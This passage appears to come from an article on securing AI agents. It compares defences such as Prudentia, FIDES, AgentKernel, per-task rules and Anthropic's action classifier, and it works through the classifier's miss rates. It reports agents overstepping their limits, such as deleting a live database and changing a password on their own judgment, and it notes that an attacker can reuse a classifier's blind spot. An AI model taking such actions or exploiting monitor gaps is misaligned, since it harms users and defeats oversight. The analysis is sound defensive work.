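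On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without asking a person, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed only 24.3% without help. This comparison assumes that people reject harmful actions when the agent asks. That is optimistic, since most testers in Anthropic's study let a dangerous command through, though users may pay more attention to one request than to ten. On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia blocked every attack and never needed approval.

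AgentKernel tries to join this kind of tracking to operating system enforcement. Zou and colleagues place a separate component between the agent and its models, tools and stored memory. It verifies the agent's identity, filters and labels incoming content, and keeps the labels when the agent saves something to memory. Before a tool starts, AgentKernel allows only those permissions that the developer, the operator and the current context all grant:

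*S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx*

It then uses eBPF to apply the limits to the tool's system calls, including those of any processes the tool starts.

Zou and colleagues present AgentKernel's architecture, a security analysis and a comparison with other systems. They don't list benchmark results among their contributions, so it's still unclear how useful AgentKernel is for agents at work. Its trusted computing base includes the local component, a remote identity registry and the filtering software. For enforcement to work, the agent must also have no other route to the same tools or data.

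### Why origin rules don't catch run B

None of these designs would reliably stop run B. The developer asked the agent to change the refund code, so Progent's rules have to allow the edit, the tests and the push. If the request and the code are both trusted, CaMeL and FIDES have no untrusted influence to block. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that information-flow control cannot prevent a model from misunderstanding its task.

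FIDES showed a mild version of this problem in a banking test. The user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent decided from its amount that a transaction was suspicious, and changed the password without reading the untrusted description. FIDES allowed the change because only trusted data had influenced it.

Labels are also harder to use with coding agents. A project contains packages, bug reports and code from many people, so strict labelling would mark most of it as untrusted and block the final push. An operator who instead marks the whole project as trusted loses much of the protection.

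Per-task rules look more promising for preventing accidental deletions. Rules for routine work at PocketOS would not have needed to permit deleting the live database, so they could have blocked the deletion, provided the agent could reach the database only through a tool the rules covered.

### Asking another model

A second language model can compare the code with the developer's request, so it has different information in run A than in run B. It still has to detect that "claim" is the wrong variable.

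Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the classifier in Claude Code's automatic mode caught about 83% of overeager actions and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands. At those rates, the classifier usefully reduces risk with little interruption. If an agent issued 10,000 commands, ten of them overeager, the classifier would catch about eight of the ten and block about 40 harmless commands.

The 83% detection rate was measured on 52 real actions that Anthropic had collected. With a sample of that size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%, even if future actions resemble the past ones. They may not, because newer models make different mistakes and work on different tasks.

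The classifier misses 17% of overeager actions, so there is no guarantee that it will catch any particular deletion. If its errors were independent, its chance of catching all ten in a set of ten overeager actions would be 0.83¹⁰, or about 16%. Its errors are probably not independent, because it may make the same mistake whenever the same situation recurs. An attacker who finds one such mistake can use it repeatedly.

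Anthropic's later tests of newer models gave better results, but even the higher rate is not a guarantee. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox.

Classifiers and reversible effects work well together because they fail in different ways. If the classifier allows a mistaken file edit, the developer can still discard it. An email or a payment may be impossible to undo, so a stricter classifier or a person's approval is most worth the delay for those actions.
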